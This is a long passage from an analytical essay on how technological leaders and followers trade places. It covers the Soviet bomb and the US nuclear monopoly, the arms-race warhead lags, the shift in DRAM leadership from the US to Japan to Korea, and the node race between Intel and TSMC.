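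Uranium was the Soviet program's main bottleneck at first. Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, report that the Soviet Union had about five tonnes in 1945. Soviet scientists found a hidden stock in Germany, of 45 tonnes of uranium by one account and 100 tons of uranium oxide by another. This find saved them perhaps a year on their first experimental reactor. More than 250 survey teams then searched the Soviet Union for uranium, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied much of the early ore. By 1955 the Soviet Union had acquired 6,800 tonnes.

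The next bottleneck was plutonium. The first Soviet production reactor, which held 150 tonnes of uranium, started in June 1948. The chemical process for extracting the plutonium then worked so badly that engineers had to redevelop it. Workers without masks or shielding swept up plutonium dust by hand, and many of them died in the 1950s. By the end of June 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for one bomb, which it tested two months later.

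Groves was therefore right about what would be difficult. In Gordin's view, he failed to account for Stalin, who could put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's other needs. Even so, the Soviet project missed the 1947 date that Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had originally promised.

The Soviet crash programme took four years to build a bomb, while the American project had taken about three and a half. The Soviet effort was slower even though its team knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known, and even though the American government had published an official account of its project days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Of the 49-month Soviet lag, roughly 43 months came from starting in earnest later and six from taking longer. By Gordin's account, no country has ever built its first bomb faster than the Americans did.

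### How much time did spying save?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb largely copied the American design. Historians are still identifying other spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

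Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union fall between one and three years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) gives a minimum of 18 months, and the Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's research, says that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying.

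These figures are less reliable than their agreement suggests. The Joint Committee's staff reasoned that knowing early in the war what the spies later passed on would have put the American programme 18 months further ahead. But much of that saving would have come from avoiding false starts in separating uranium-235, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Wellerstein (2015), replying to readers of *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can quantify the saving, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work. Moreover, most of the effort of making a bomb goes into producing the uranium-235 or plutonium, and the spies helped less with that.

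Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that spies rather than physicists produced the Soviet bomb, but Yuli Khariton had been its chief designer and had reason to credit the physicists. Vladimir Barkovsky also denied that spying had played the most important part, which is more telling because he was a senior Soviet intelligence officer. He said that spying had saved time, but that practical skill in making plutonium and metal parts was almost impossible to steal.

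The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951, 25 months after it tested the copy. Its designers would probably have finished sooner if they had not been working on the copy first, although they also learned a good deal from it. It therefore seems plausible that copying saved one or two years. Two more years of monopoly would have mattered, because the American stockpile grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to about 440 in 1951.

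### Why the monopoly gave so little control

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs.

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bombs | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

The table uses official stockpile figures that the American government later released. Carnegie Quarterly gives 56 weapons for 1948. Truman did not learn how small the stockpile was until April 1947, but Fuchs had helped Soviet leaders work it out.

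The bombs were also hard to use. The historian David Rosenberg found that the military kept them in pieces, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Until well into 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them, all based in New Mexico. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that summer, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none could carry an atomic bomb.

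In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. It also concluded that the attack would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

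The Soviet army made Western Europe a kind of hostage. Western planners credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions, while the United States had about ten after demobilizing. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later showed that many of the Soviet divisions existed largely on paper, but American leaders had to act on what they believed at the time. If the Soviet army had occupied France, the United States would have faced the prospect of using atomic bombs on the countries it was trying to free.

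Soviet leaders took care not to appear frightened. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to apply political pressure and thought any concession would invite more pressure. Stalin therefore took a harder line on Berlin and Eastern Europe than he might otherwise have. American officials talked of the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations, but according to Carnegie Quarterly they never worked out a clear strategy for using it.

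The bomb may have prevented a Soviet attack on Western Europe, which would have been a large benefit, but it is hard to credit the bomb with this because Stalin may never have intended to attack. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to avoid war in the late 1940s and expected the next one in 20 or 30 years.

### The case for using the advantage

Some people wanted the United States to act before its advantage disappeared. Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any other power's ability to make atomic weapons unless that power was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged the Americans to tell the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see its cities destroyed.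 The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking early.

They reasoned that the Soviet Union could not yet strike American cities but would eventually be able to, so every year of delay made a confrontation more dangerous. If war was likely anyway, they thought it was better to fight it soon. Russell and Churchill hoped an ultimatum would make fighting unnecessary.

American governments repeatedly rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a strategy review completed in April 1950, said that a surprise attack would be morally repugnant to many Americans and was unlikely to force a Soviet surrender. That summer the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for saying publicly that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic plants in a week. President Eisenhower's government considered preventive war again in 1954 and ruled it out.

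The practical objections were strong even for someone who accepted the moral case. Anderson's plan required knowing where the plants were, but the CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union and in 1947 believed the country had at most a small experimental reactor. An ultimatum demanding inspection would have avoided this problem only if Stalin had given in, and his behaviour over Berlin suggests he would have defied it. After a victory, the United States would also have had to occupy or police the country for as long as it might rebuild.

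The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, and by the time it had hundreds, its monopoly was over. Holloway cites a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, the study concluded, the American arsenal was much more powerful and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

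The better case that the United States missed an opportunity to disarm the Soviet Union concerns the early 1950s, when the Soviets had bombs but few means of delivering them to American cities. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that many officials then saw the American advantage as a "wasting asset". He argues that the growing stockpile made American leaders more willing to escalate the Korean War by 1953. This is evidence that superiority affected policy at the margin, but it falls well short of showing that the United States could have disarmed its rival.

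According to the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), the policy of containment, which aimed to stop Soviet expansion without attacking, originally assumed that the United States would have about a decade to benefit from its monopoly. The Soviet test cut that to four years.

### Later lags in the arms race

The Soviet lag varied widely from one weapon to the next, and twice the Soviet Union was first.

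| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb, counting the Soviet test of 1953 | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb, counting the Soviet test of 1955 | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | November 1958 | August 1957 | none (Soviet Union 15 months ahead) |
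| Satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 | none (Soviet Union 4 months ahead) |
| Submarine with 16 missiles that it could fire under water | 1960 | 1967 | 7 years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | 1970 | about 1975 | 5 years |

A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. In the American design tested in 1952, a fission bomb compressed a separate stage of fusion fuel, which allowed almost unlimited power. The test yielded about ten megatons, equivalent to ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet bomb of 1953 placed layers of fusion fuel around a fission core. It yielded 0.4 megatons, and Reed and Kramish attribute only 15 to 20% of that to fusion. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955, so three years is a fairer measure of the American lead than the gap between the 1952 and 1953 tests.

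But the American device of 1952 was the size of a building and no aircraft could carry it, whereas both Soviet bombs were weapons. The United States did not drop a thermonuclear bomb from an aircraft until May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. The lag therefore depends on whether one compares demonstrations of the physics or usable weapons.

With the hydrogen bomb, the two sides started almost together. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Soviet physicists had recommended a similar programme the previous summer, but the police chief Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the atomic project, did not act until he learned of Truman's announcement. Stalin approved the work within a month. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for the bomb, but these proved unworkable, so the Soviet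 designers had to find the two-stage method themselves.

The early Soviet lead in missiles did not last. Soviet engineers had built a very large rocket because they expected it to carry a very heavy warhead. It was excellent for launching satellites, but it took hours to prepare and was too expensive to deploy in large numbers. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in Soviet favour, but by September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The United States soon had far more.

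### Warhead counts after the monopoly

The next table uses warhead counts from the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The American figures are official, while the Soviet ones are estimates. For each Soviet count, the last column shows how many years earlier the United States had that many warheads.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio | Absolute gap | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
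| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | – |
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 60 | 295 | 4 to 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 | 12 | 2,200 | 6 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 12 | 17,000 | 6 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 | 5 | 25,000 | 8 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 | 2.2 | 14,400 | 11 |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | 1.8 | 12,000 | 13 |

The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 60 to less than 2, but the absolute gap grew until 1965 and the lag was still growing in 1972. In the 1950s the American stockpile grew by about 50% a year, so a lag of six years amounted to a twelvefold lead. The stockpile stopped growing after the mid-1960s, and a lag of 11 years then amounted to little more than a twofold lead. As with Finnish wages after 1976, the lag grew because the follower was working through levels that the leader had passed very quickly. The Soviet Union caught up in total warheads in about 1978.

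Total warhead counts include short-range weapons that could not reach the other country, and they do not measure explosive power. The total explosive power of the American stockpile peaked in 1960, when its warheads were fewer but much larger. When the two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons in May 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054, but the United States was already fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each.

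Holloway says that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union decided to match the size of the American nuclear arsenal. Its leaders did so because they thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals, not because they had a particular list of targets in mind.

### Why more warheads came to matter less

The strategist Bernard Brodie pointed out in 1946 that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy an enemy's economy, having 6,000 would add little. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the American defence department in the 1960s, later published calculations that show how quickly the returns from additional weapons diminished.

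| One-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Raising the number of warheads from 400 to 1,600 would have destroyed almost no more industry, because the first few hundred would already have hit most of it. The figures are probably too low because they leave out deaths from later famine and disease.

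Extra warheads could still be valuable if they destroyed the follower's weapons before the follower could use them. Suppose the follower has 200 missiles at fixed sites, and each attacking warhead has an independent 80% chance of destroying its target. On average, 40 missiles survive an attack with one warhead per missile, eight survive an attack with two, and one or two survive an attack with three. A leader with 600 warheads to spare is therefore in a much stronger position than one with 200.

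If the follower puts 100 of its missiles on submarines that the leader cannot find, at least 100 missiles survive however many warheads the leader has. By the figures above, 100 one-megaton warheads can destroy more than half of a large country's industry, so a larger numerical advantage then gives the leader little protection. The United States began to acquire a force that could survive an attack in 1960. The Soviet Union acquired one later in the decade, as it put missiles into hardened underground silos and sent modern submarines to sea.

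Before then, American superiority may have been usable in principle. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, helped draft a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet bombers and missiles. President Kennedy did not adopt it. Nobody could promise that the attack would find every weapon, and even a few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans.

The Cuban missile crisis is the most disputed test of whether nuclear superiority mattered. The United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and an even larger advantage in missiles that could reach the other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, and five other former officials wrote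 in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not decided the outcome, and gave more credit to American conventional forces in the Caribbean. But Khrushchev had sent the missiles partly to make up for Soviet nuclear inferiority, so at least one of the two leaders thought the balance mattered.

Statistical studies disagree about whether a nuclear advantage helps a country prevail in disputes. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compared crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. He argues that a country which would suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied coercive threats instead and found that nuclear powers succeeded no more often than other countries, even when they had a nuclear advantage. Neither result is conclusive, because there have been few crises between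 nuclear powers and many of them involved the same two countries.

A stronger objection is that weapons which seem safe may not be. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that the United States could track many Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War, largely by the noise they made. If so, part of the Soviet force was more vulnerable than it appeared from its numbers, and an American lead in sensors and quiet submarines was still worth having after a lead in warheads had lost most of its value.

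## Memory chips: from the United States to Japan to South Korea

The leading country in memory chips changed twice in about 20 years, from the United States to Japan around 1980 and from Japan to South Korea in the 1990s. The technology improved very quickly throughout. Between 1971 and 1994, the capacity of the largest chip on the market grew by about 62% a year, faster than the American nuclear stockpile grew in the 1950s.

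### A new generation every three years

Most of a computer's working memory is dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. A DRAM chip is a grid of cells, each with a capacitor and a transistor. The capacitor stores one bit (a 0 or a 1) as the presence or absence of electric charge, and the transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away, so the computer must keep refreshing it, and the chip loses its contents when the power goes off.

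Because one maker's chips can usually replace another's, makers compete mainly on price, reliability and how many cells they can fit on a chip. Until the 1990s, each generation had four times the capacity of the last, starting with Intel's 1K chip, which held about a thousand bits. The table's years and first makers come from *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008), and its shares come from *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller).

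| Generation | First sold | First maker | Peak American share | Peak Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1971 | Intel (US) | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 1975 | Texas Instruments (US) | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | 1977 | Mostek (US) | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 1980 | Hitachi (Japan) | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | 1983 | Fujitsu (Japan) | 8% | 92% |
| 1M | 1986 | Toshiba (Japan) | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 1989 | Hitachi (Japan) | 2% | 98% |

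The shares leave out chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the figures seem to compare only American and Japanese makers, although South Korean firms also sold 1M and 4M chips.

A firm one generation behind sold chips that held a quarter as much data as the leader's. It could still find buyers because older generations stayed on the market for years. Sales of 64K chips peaked in 1987, seven years after Hitachi introduced them. But prices were highest at the start of a generation, when few firms could make the chip.

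Sources that put Japan's peak share at about half count all chips, not just DRAM. By that measure, Langlois and Steinmueller give Japan 28% of the world market in 1978 and 48% in 1989, when the United States had 43%. Japan's share of DRAM alone was much higher. *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, puts it at 80% in 1987, and Chuma and Hashimoto find that it stayed above 70% until about 1990.

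South Korean firms then caught up over successive generations of chips. They sold their first 64K chips in 1984, four years after Hitachi. Samsung began producing 4M chips in 1989, the same year as Hitachi. In 1994, Samsung and the Japanese firm NEC were the first to sell 64M chips. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) dates Samsung's lead in DRAM from 1992 and its lead in all memory chips from 1993. South Korea passed Japan in memory chips in 1999. By the mid-2000s, Japan's share of DRAM was about 10%.

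### How much did experience help?

When Japan was ahead, many Americans feared that its lead would reinforce itself, because making one generation of chips would teach Japanese firms to make the next one cheaply. Irwin and Klenow (1994) tested this in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, using quarterly sales by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations from 4K to 16M.

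Experience matters in this industry because it reduces the share of faulty chips, which can be as high as 90% of a factory's output early in a chip generation and later falls below 10%. If each batch costs the same to make, a fall from 90% to 10% cuts the cost of a working chip by a factor of nine.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that each firm chooses its output in response to its rivals' output, and that buyers purchase 1.8% less when the price rises by 1%. A firm's cost for one more chip, minus the value of the experience it gains by making it, is then:

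cost = price × (1 − market share/1.8)

A firm with 18% of the market, for example, has a cost 10% below the price. Irwin and Klenow then estimated how cost fell as experience grew, and defined experience as:

experience = own output + a × output of other firms in the same country + b × output of foreign firms

Each output is the total produced so far in that generation. If a and b are zero, firms learn only from their own production. If both are one, firms learn as much from a rival's chips as from their own.

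On average, the cost of making memory chips fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. It made no clear difference whether the rival was domestic or foreign, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

Even this partial learning from rivals greatly reduces the leader's advantage, because the rivals together make most of the chips. Suppose the leader made 20% of the chips in a generation and a follower made 5%. If firms learned only from their own production, the leader's costs would be 36% lower than the follower's. If a and b are both 0.3, they are only about 8% lower.

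Experience with one generation of chips was also usually of little use in making the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it carried over substantially in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms entered the market with 64K chips while five left, and four entered with 256K chips while three left.

Each new generation of DRAM chips gave followers an opening, every three to five years, because the leader's experience lost most of its value and every firm again began by making mostly faulty chips. A follower with enough money and good engineers could start at about the same time as the leader, with similar costs. But unlike the leader in the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, the leading DRAM makers also switched to the new technology, so a follower had to invest more than they did or make better chips.

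The evidence on carry-over is inconclusive. Irwin and Klenow's method gives each firm its own cost level in each generation, so a lasting advantage in engineering or management would not count as carry-over. Their estimates for individual generations are also fragile. When they allowed for a steady trend over time, the learning rate for 1M chips fell to about 1% and the rate for 4M chips rose to 32%. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found that learning between generations was pervasive in EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests why carry-over might be incomplete: some of what engineers learn applies only where they developed a process, so the firm loses it when it moves the process.

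### Why Japan overtook the United States

Japanese chips were cheaper and more reliable than American ones. Shin reports that when the computer maker Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese firms in 1980, the best American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's. For the 64K generation, Japanese firms chose a cautious design that they could make with their existing process. American firms tried new designs and new processes at the same time, and several ran into production problems.

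Japanese firms also had steadier funding. Most American chipmakers were independent companies that cut investment during slumps and ran short of capacity when demand recovered. Their Japanese rivals were divisions of large electronics companies, which could support them with profits from other products. From 1973 to 1978, Japanese chipmakers invested 17.8% of their sales, compared with 12% for American ones. A recession delayed American production of 16K chips, and by mid-1979 Japanese firms had 42% of that market.

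The government's role is harder to judge. From 1976 to 1980, Japan's trade ministry and five companies ran a joint research programme that cost about $330 million, of which the government paid 40%. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that the companies had opposed sharing a laboratory, the feature foreign observers admired, and that only 15 to 20% of the budget went to joint research. Much of the work was on drawing circuits with electron beams or X-rays, which had still not replaced light two decades later.

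Shin gives the programme more credit, mainly for changing Japanese firms' target. They had repeatedly caught up with one generation of American chips just as the Americans introduced the next. In the late 1970s they worked on 16K and 64K chips in parallel, and they had a 64K chip at about the same time as the Americans. This change explains the timing better than the shared laboratory does, although the firms might have made it without a government programme.

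Prices fell sharply during a recession in 1985, and all but two of the American firms that sold DRAM on the open market stopped making it. The two that continued were Texas Instruments, which made its DRAM in Japan, and Micron, which made its chips in Idaho.

### The 1986 trade agreement and Samsung's rise

In 1986 Japan agreed to stop its firms from selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices and to give foreign chipmakers better access to its market. The Japanese government pressed firms to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had the same effect as raising Japanese firms' costs by about 25% for 64K and 256K chips. The price of 256K chips stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years.

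The agreement came too late to help most American DRAM makers. Japanese firms earned an extra $3 billion to $4 billion from the higher prices, while Samsung and other newcomers gained time to recover their investments. Samsung needed that time because its memory business lost money for its first seven years and survived on support from the rest of the group. South Korea's government had been sceptical. A public research institute had advised it that only a country with more than 100 million people and an income per head above $10,000 could support a chip industry.

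Samsung invested more than its rivals, often during slumps. Between 1987 and 1992 its chip division spent about 40% of its revenue on plant and equipment, almost twice the industry average. In this period it switched from 6-inch to 8-inch silicon wafers, the discs on which firms make chips. By Samsung's figures, the new equipment normally cost 1.4 times as much as the old and produced 1.8 times as much, which would have cut the capital cost per unit by 22%. But the industry was in recession and suppliers offered discounts, so Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much and cut the capital cost per unit by a third. It later got similar discounts on equipment for 12-inch wafers. A factory ordered during a slump also has a good chance of opening after prices have recovered.

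The Japanese leaders could have done the same, but they expected DRAM to become a low-profit commodity and invested in specialized chips instead. Toshiba and NEC also chose the wrong way to fit more cells on a chip. They dug the cells into the silicon, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked them on top. Too many of Toshiba's and NEC's chips were faulty, so the two companies had to switch to stacking, which delayed their 4M chips.

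Japanese firms lost the market while they still led in research. Chuma and Hashimoto show that Japanese firms presented most of the new designs at the industry's main conference from the 256K to the 1G generation, while Samsung appeared there infrequently until the late 1990s and Micron not at all. Samsung and Micron were better at production. Samsung cut the time to make a 64M chip from 90 days in early 1996 to little more than 30 in late 1998, when Japanese firms still needed 60 or more. The price per bit fell by about 42% a year on average between 1995 and 2005, so each extra month in the factory cost a firm 4 to 5% of the selling price. This fits Ding's view that using a technology well matters more than inventing it.

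DRAM prices collapsed in 1996, and the Japanese firms gave up one by one. Fujitsu left the market in 1998, Hitachi and NEC combined their DRAM businesses as Elpida in 1999, Toshiba left in 2001, and Mitsubishi left in 2002.

### Inherited skills and current demand

Langlois and Steinmueller argue that no way of organizing the industry is always best, and that firms succeed when the capabilities they have inherited fit current demand. In the early 1970s, pocket and desktop calculators used almost half of Japan's integrated circuits, which led Japanese firms to develop CMOS, a low-power type of circuit. By 1984 CMOS had become cheaper than the type American firms preferred, and much of the Americans' experience was obsolete.

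American firms that had left DRAM concentrated on chips that were harder to design, and the growth of personal computers increased demand for these chips. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged the American industry too fragmented to compete with Japan's. By 1993 the United States was again the largest supplier of chips overall, although it had not regained its lead in DRAM.

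This view explains how the same fragmented industry could look weak in 1985 and strong in 1993. But it is easier to see in hindsight which capabilities fit demand than to predict which will. The view also does not explain why Samsung, which belonged to a diversified group much like its Japanese rivals, beat them at making the same product. Samsung's heavier investment and faster production explain that better.

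### Why only three large firms remained

New generations of chips kept arriving after 1993, but no other firm took the overall lead from Samsung for three decades. Siebert and Zulehner, in *The Impact of Market Demand and Innovation*, note that a firm must recover its research spending on each new generation to survive. Each slump could therefore force firms out of the market, and newcomers rarely replaced them.

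New generations of chips also began to give followers less chance to catch up. Samsung developed 16M, 64M and 256M chips almost simultaneously and used techniques from the later ones to shrink the earlier ones. Its 16M chip went from 127 square millimetres in 1991 to 60 at the end of 1995, so many more fit on a wafer. A follower that had just learned to make the original version was then competing with a much cheaper one. After the 64M generation, makers began to double capacity instead of quadrupling it, which probably made each change of generation less disruptive.

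Shin adds two other advantages for the leader. The number of technical standards for a DRAM chip rose from about 10 in the early 1990s to about 330 for a type called DDR2, and leading firms had more influence over those standards and learned of them earlier. Samsung could also use ageing DRAM lines to make flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Experience may therefore have carried over better than it did in the period Irwin and Klenow studied, but their data end in 1992 and cannot show whether it did.

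The other two large survivors grew partly through mergers. Hyundai and LG merged their chip businesses to form what became SK Hynix. It nearly failed, but recovered with the help of a senior engineer who had left Samsung in 2001 and knew its production methods. Micron bought Elpida in 2013.

### The position in 2026

AI again gave a follower, SK Hynix, the chance to overtake the leader, Samsung. Processors that run AI models need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stacks several DRAM chips and gives them a very wide connection to the processor. SK Hynix's lead in HBM helped it rank first in the overall DRAM market for the first three quarters of 2025, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*. Samsung regained first place in the fourth quarter.

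| Share of DRAM revenue | April–June 2025 | October–December 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | 33% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 39% | 32% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron (US) | 22% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | 4% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

These estimates are from the market research firm Counterpoint. The first three columns come from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and the last comes from a South Korean news report by 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Counterpoint expects Samsung to also lead in HBM in 2027 because customers like its newest version, HBM4.

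Revenue from ordinary DRAM has nevertheless grown faster than revenue from HBM. A Chinese report on the same research, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), says DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times its level a year earlier, mostly because of higher prices. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of total DRAM revenue fell.

The boom has helped CXMT, the first Chinese firm to win a substantial share of the market. Its third-quarter revenue was about seven times that of a year earlier, and its gross margin was almost 90%. High prices are thus paying for a follower's expansion, as they did for Samsung after 1986. Most of the industry's large new factories will not open until 2028, so the shortage may last. But CXMT's share of revenue is a poor measure of how many years behind it is technically, and Counterpoint expects that share to fall as its rivals sell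 more HBM4. American export controls also limit the equipment it can buy.

A future slump might not give challengers the opportunity Samsung had. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, large customers are signing more long-term supply contracts, which could make prices less volatile. Steadier prices would protect newcomers from ruinous losses but also give established firms less reason to cut investment.

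## Processor chips: Intel, TSMC and the shrinking number of firms at the frontier

After leaving the DRAM business in 1985, Intel concentrated on processors, the logic chips that carry out a computer's calculations. It was at or near the front of chip manufacturing from about 1997 until 2017, when Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) passed it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design and sell. Over roughly the same period, the number of firms that could make the most advanced logic chips fell from more than 20 to three.

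### Process nodes and the firms that reached them

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, a step called lithography, and each new node lets them print smaller features. A full node shrinks features by about 30% in each direction. A transistor, the switch that logic circuits are built from, then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on a chip.

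Nodes are named in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Until the late 1990s the name roughly matched the length of part of the transistor, but according to WikiChip's *Technology Node* it is now little more than a marketing label. Wong and Plummer's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* treats Intel's 10 nm node as roughly equal to the 7 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung, and Intel's 7 nm as equal to their 5 nm.

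| Node | Approximate year | Firms able to make it | Cost of a new leading-edge factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 27 | $2–3 billion |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 | $2–3 billion |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 | $2–3 billion |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 14 | $2–3 billion |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 10 | $2–3 billion |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 6 | about $5 billion |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 6 | about $5 billion |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 | about $5 billion |
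| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | about $5 billion |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | over $10 billion |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 3 | over $10 billion |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 | over $10 billion |

The years and most of the counts come from WikiChip, and the costs since 2010 come from Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing*. The earlier counts are somewhat too high because they include a few firms that reached a node years late. From 7 nm on, the table leaves out GlobalFoundries, which abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, and China's SMIC, which reached 7 nm later.

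Some of the firms that dropped out did not need smaller transistors. Texas Instruments, for example, specialized in analog chips, which gain little from them. The rest did not make enough chips to fill a large, efficient factory. Such a factory processes more than 100,000 wafers a month, and American Affairs' *Solving America’s Chip Manufacturing Crisis* puts its price at $20 billion to $30 billion. A small factory costs less in total but more per chip, partly because it has only a few of the most expensive machines and slows down whenever one of them breaks.

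Staying at the frontier was worth a lot to a firm that could fill its factories. In 2019 TSMC was the only specialist foundry making 7 nm chips. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports that TSMC's revenue per wafer was 13% higher that year than in 2014, while revenue per wafer had fallen by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC.

### When nodes began to arrive faster

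From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new node about every three years. It then kept to a two-year cycle until 2014, according to Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*. The industry's planning documents first dated the change to 1995 and later to 1998, but the change is well established. Bill Spencer of SEMATECH, the American industry's research consortium, described it in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The industry had expected 250 nm chips in 1998, three years after the previous node, but they came a year early, and 180 nm chips followed in 1999.

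Transistor density grows by 26% a year when it doubles every three years, and by 41% a year when it doubles every two. With the faster doubling, the leader's density advantage over a follower one year behind would therefore have risen from 1.26 times to 1.41 times. To keep the ratio at 1.26, the follower would have had to cut its lag from 12 months to eight.

Intel let its manufacturing slip after leaving DRAM. Flamm calculates that it reached new nodes two years after the leading memory makers in 1989 and three years after them in 1991. Intel then began moving to a new node every two years, while the rest of the industry still took three. Its lag fell to one year in 1995 and disappeared in 1997. The acceleration therefore began by erasing the memory makers' lead, because Intel sped up before they did.

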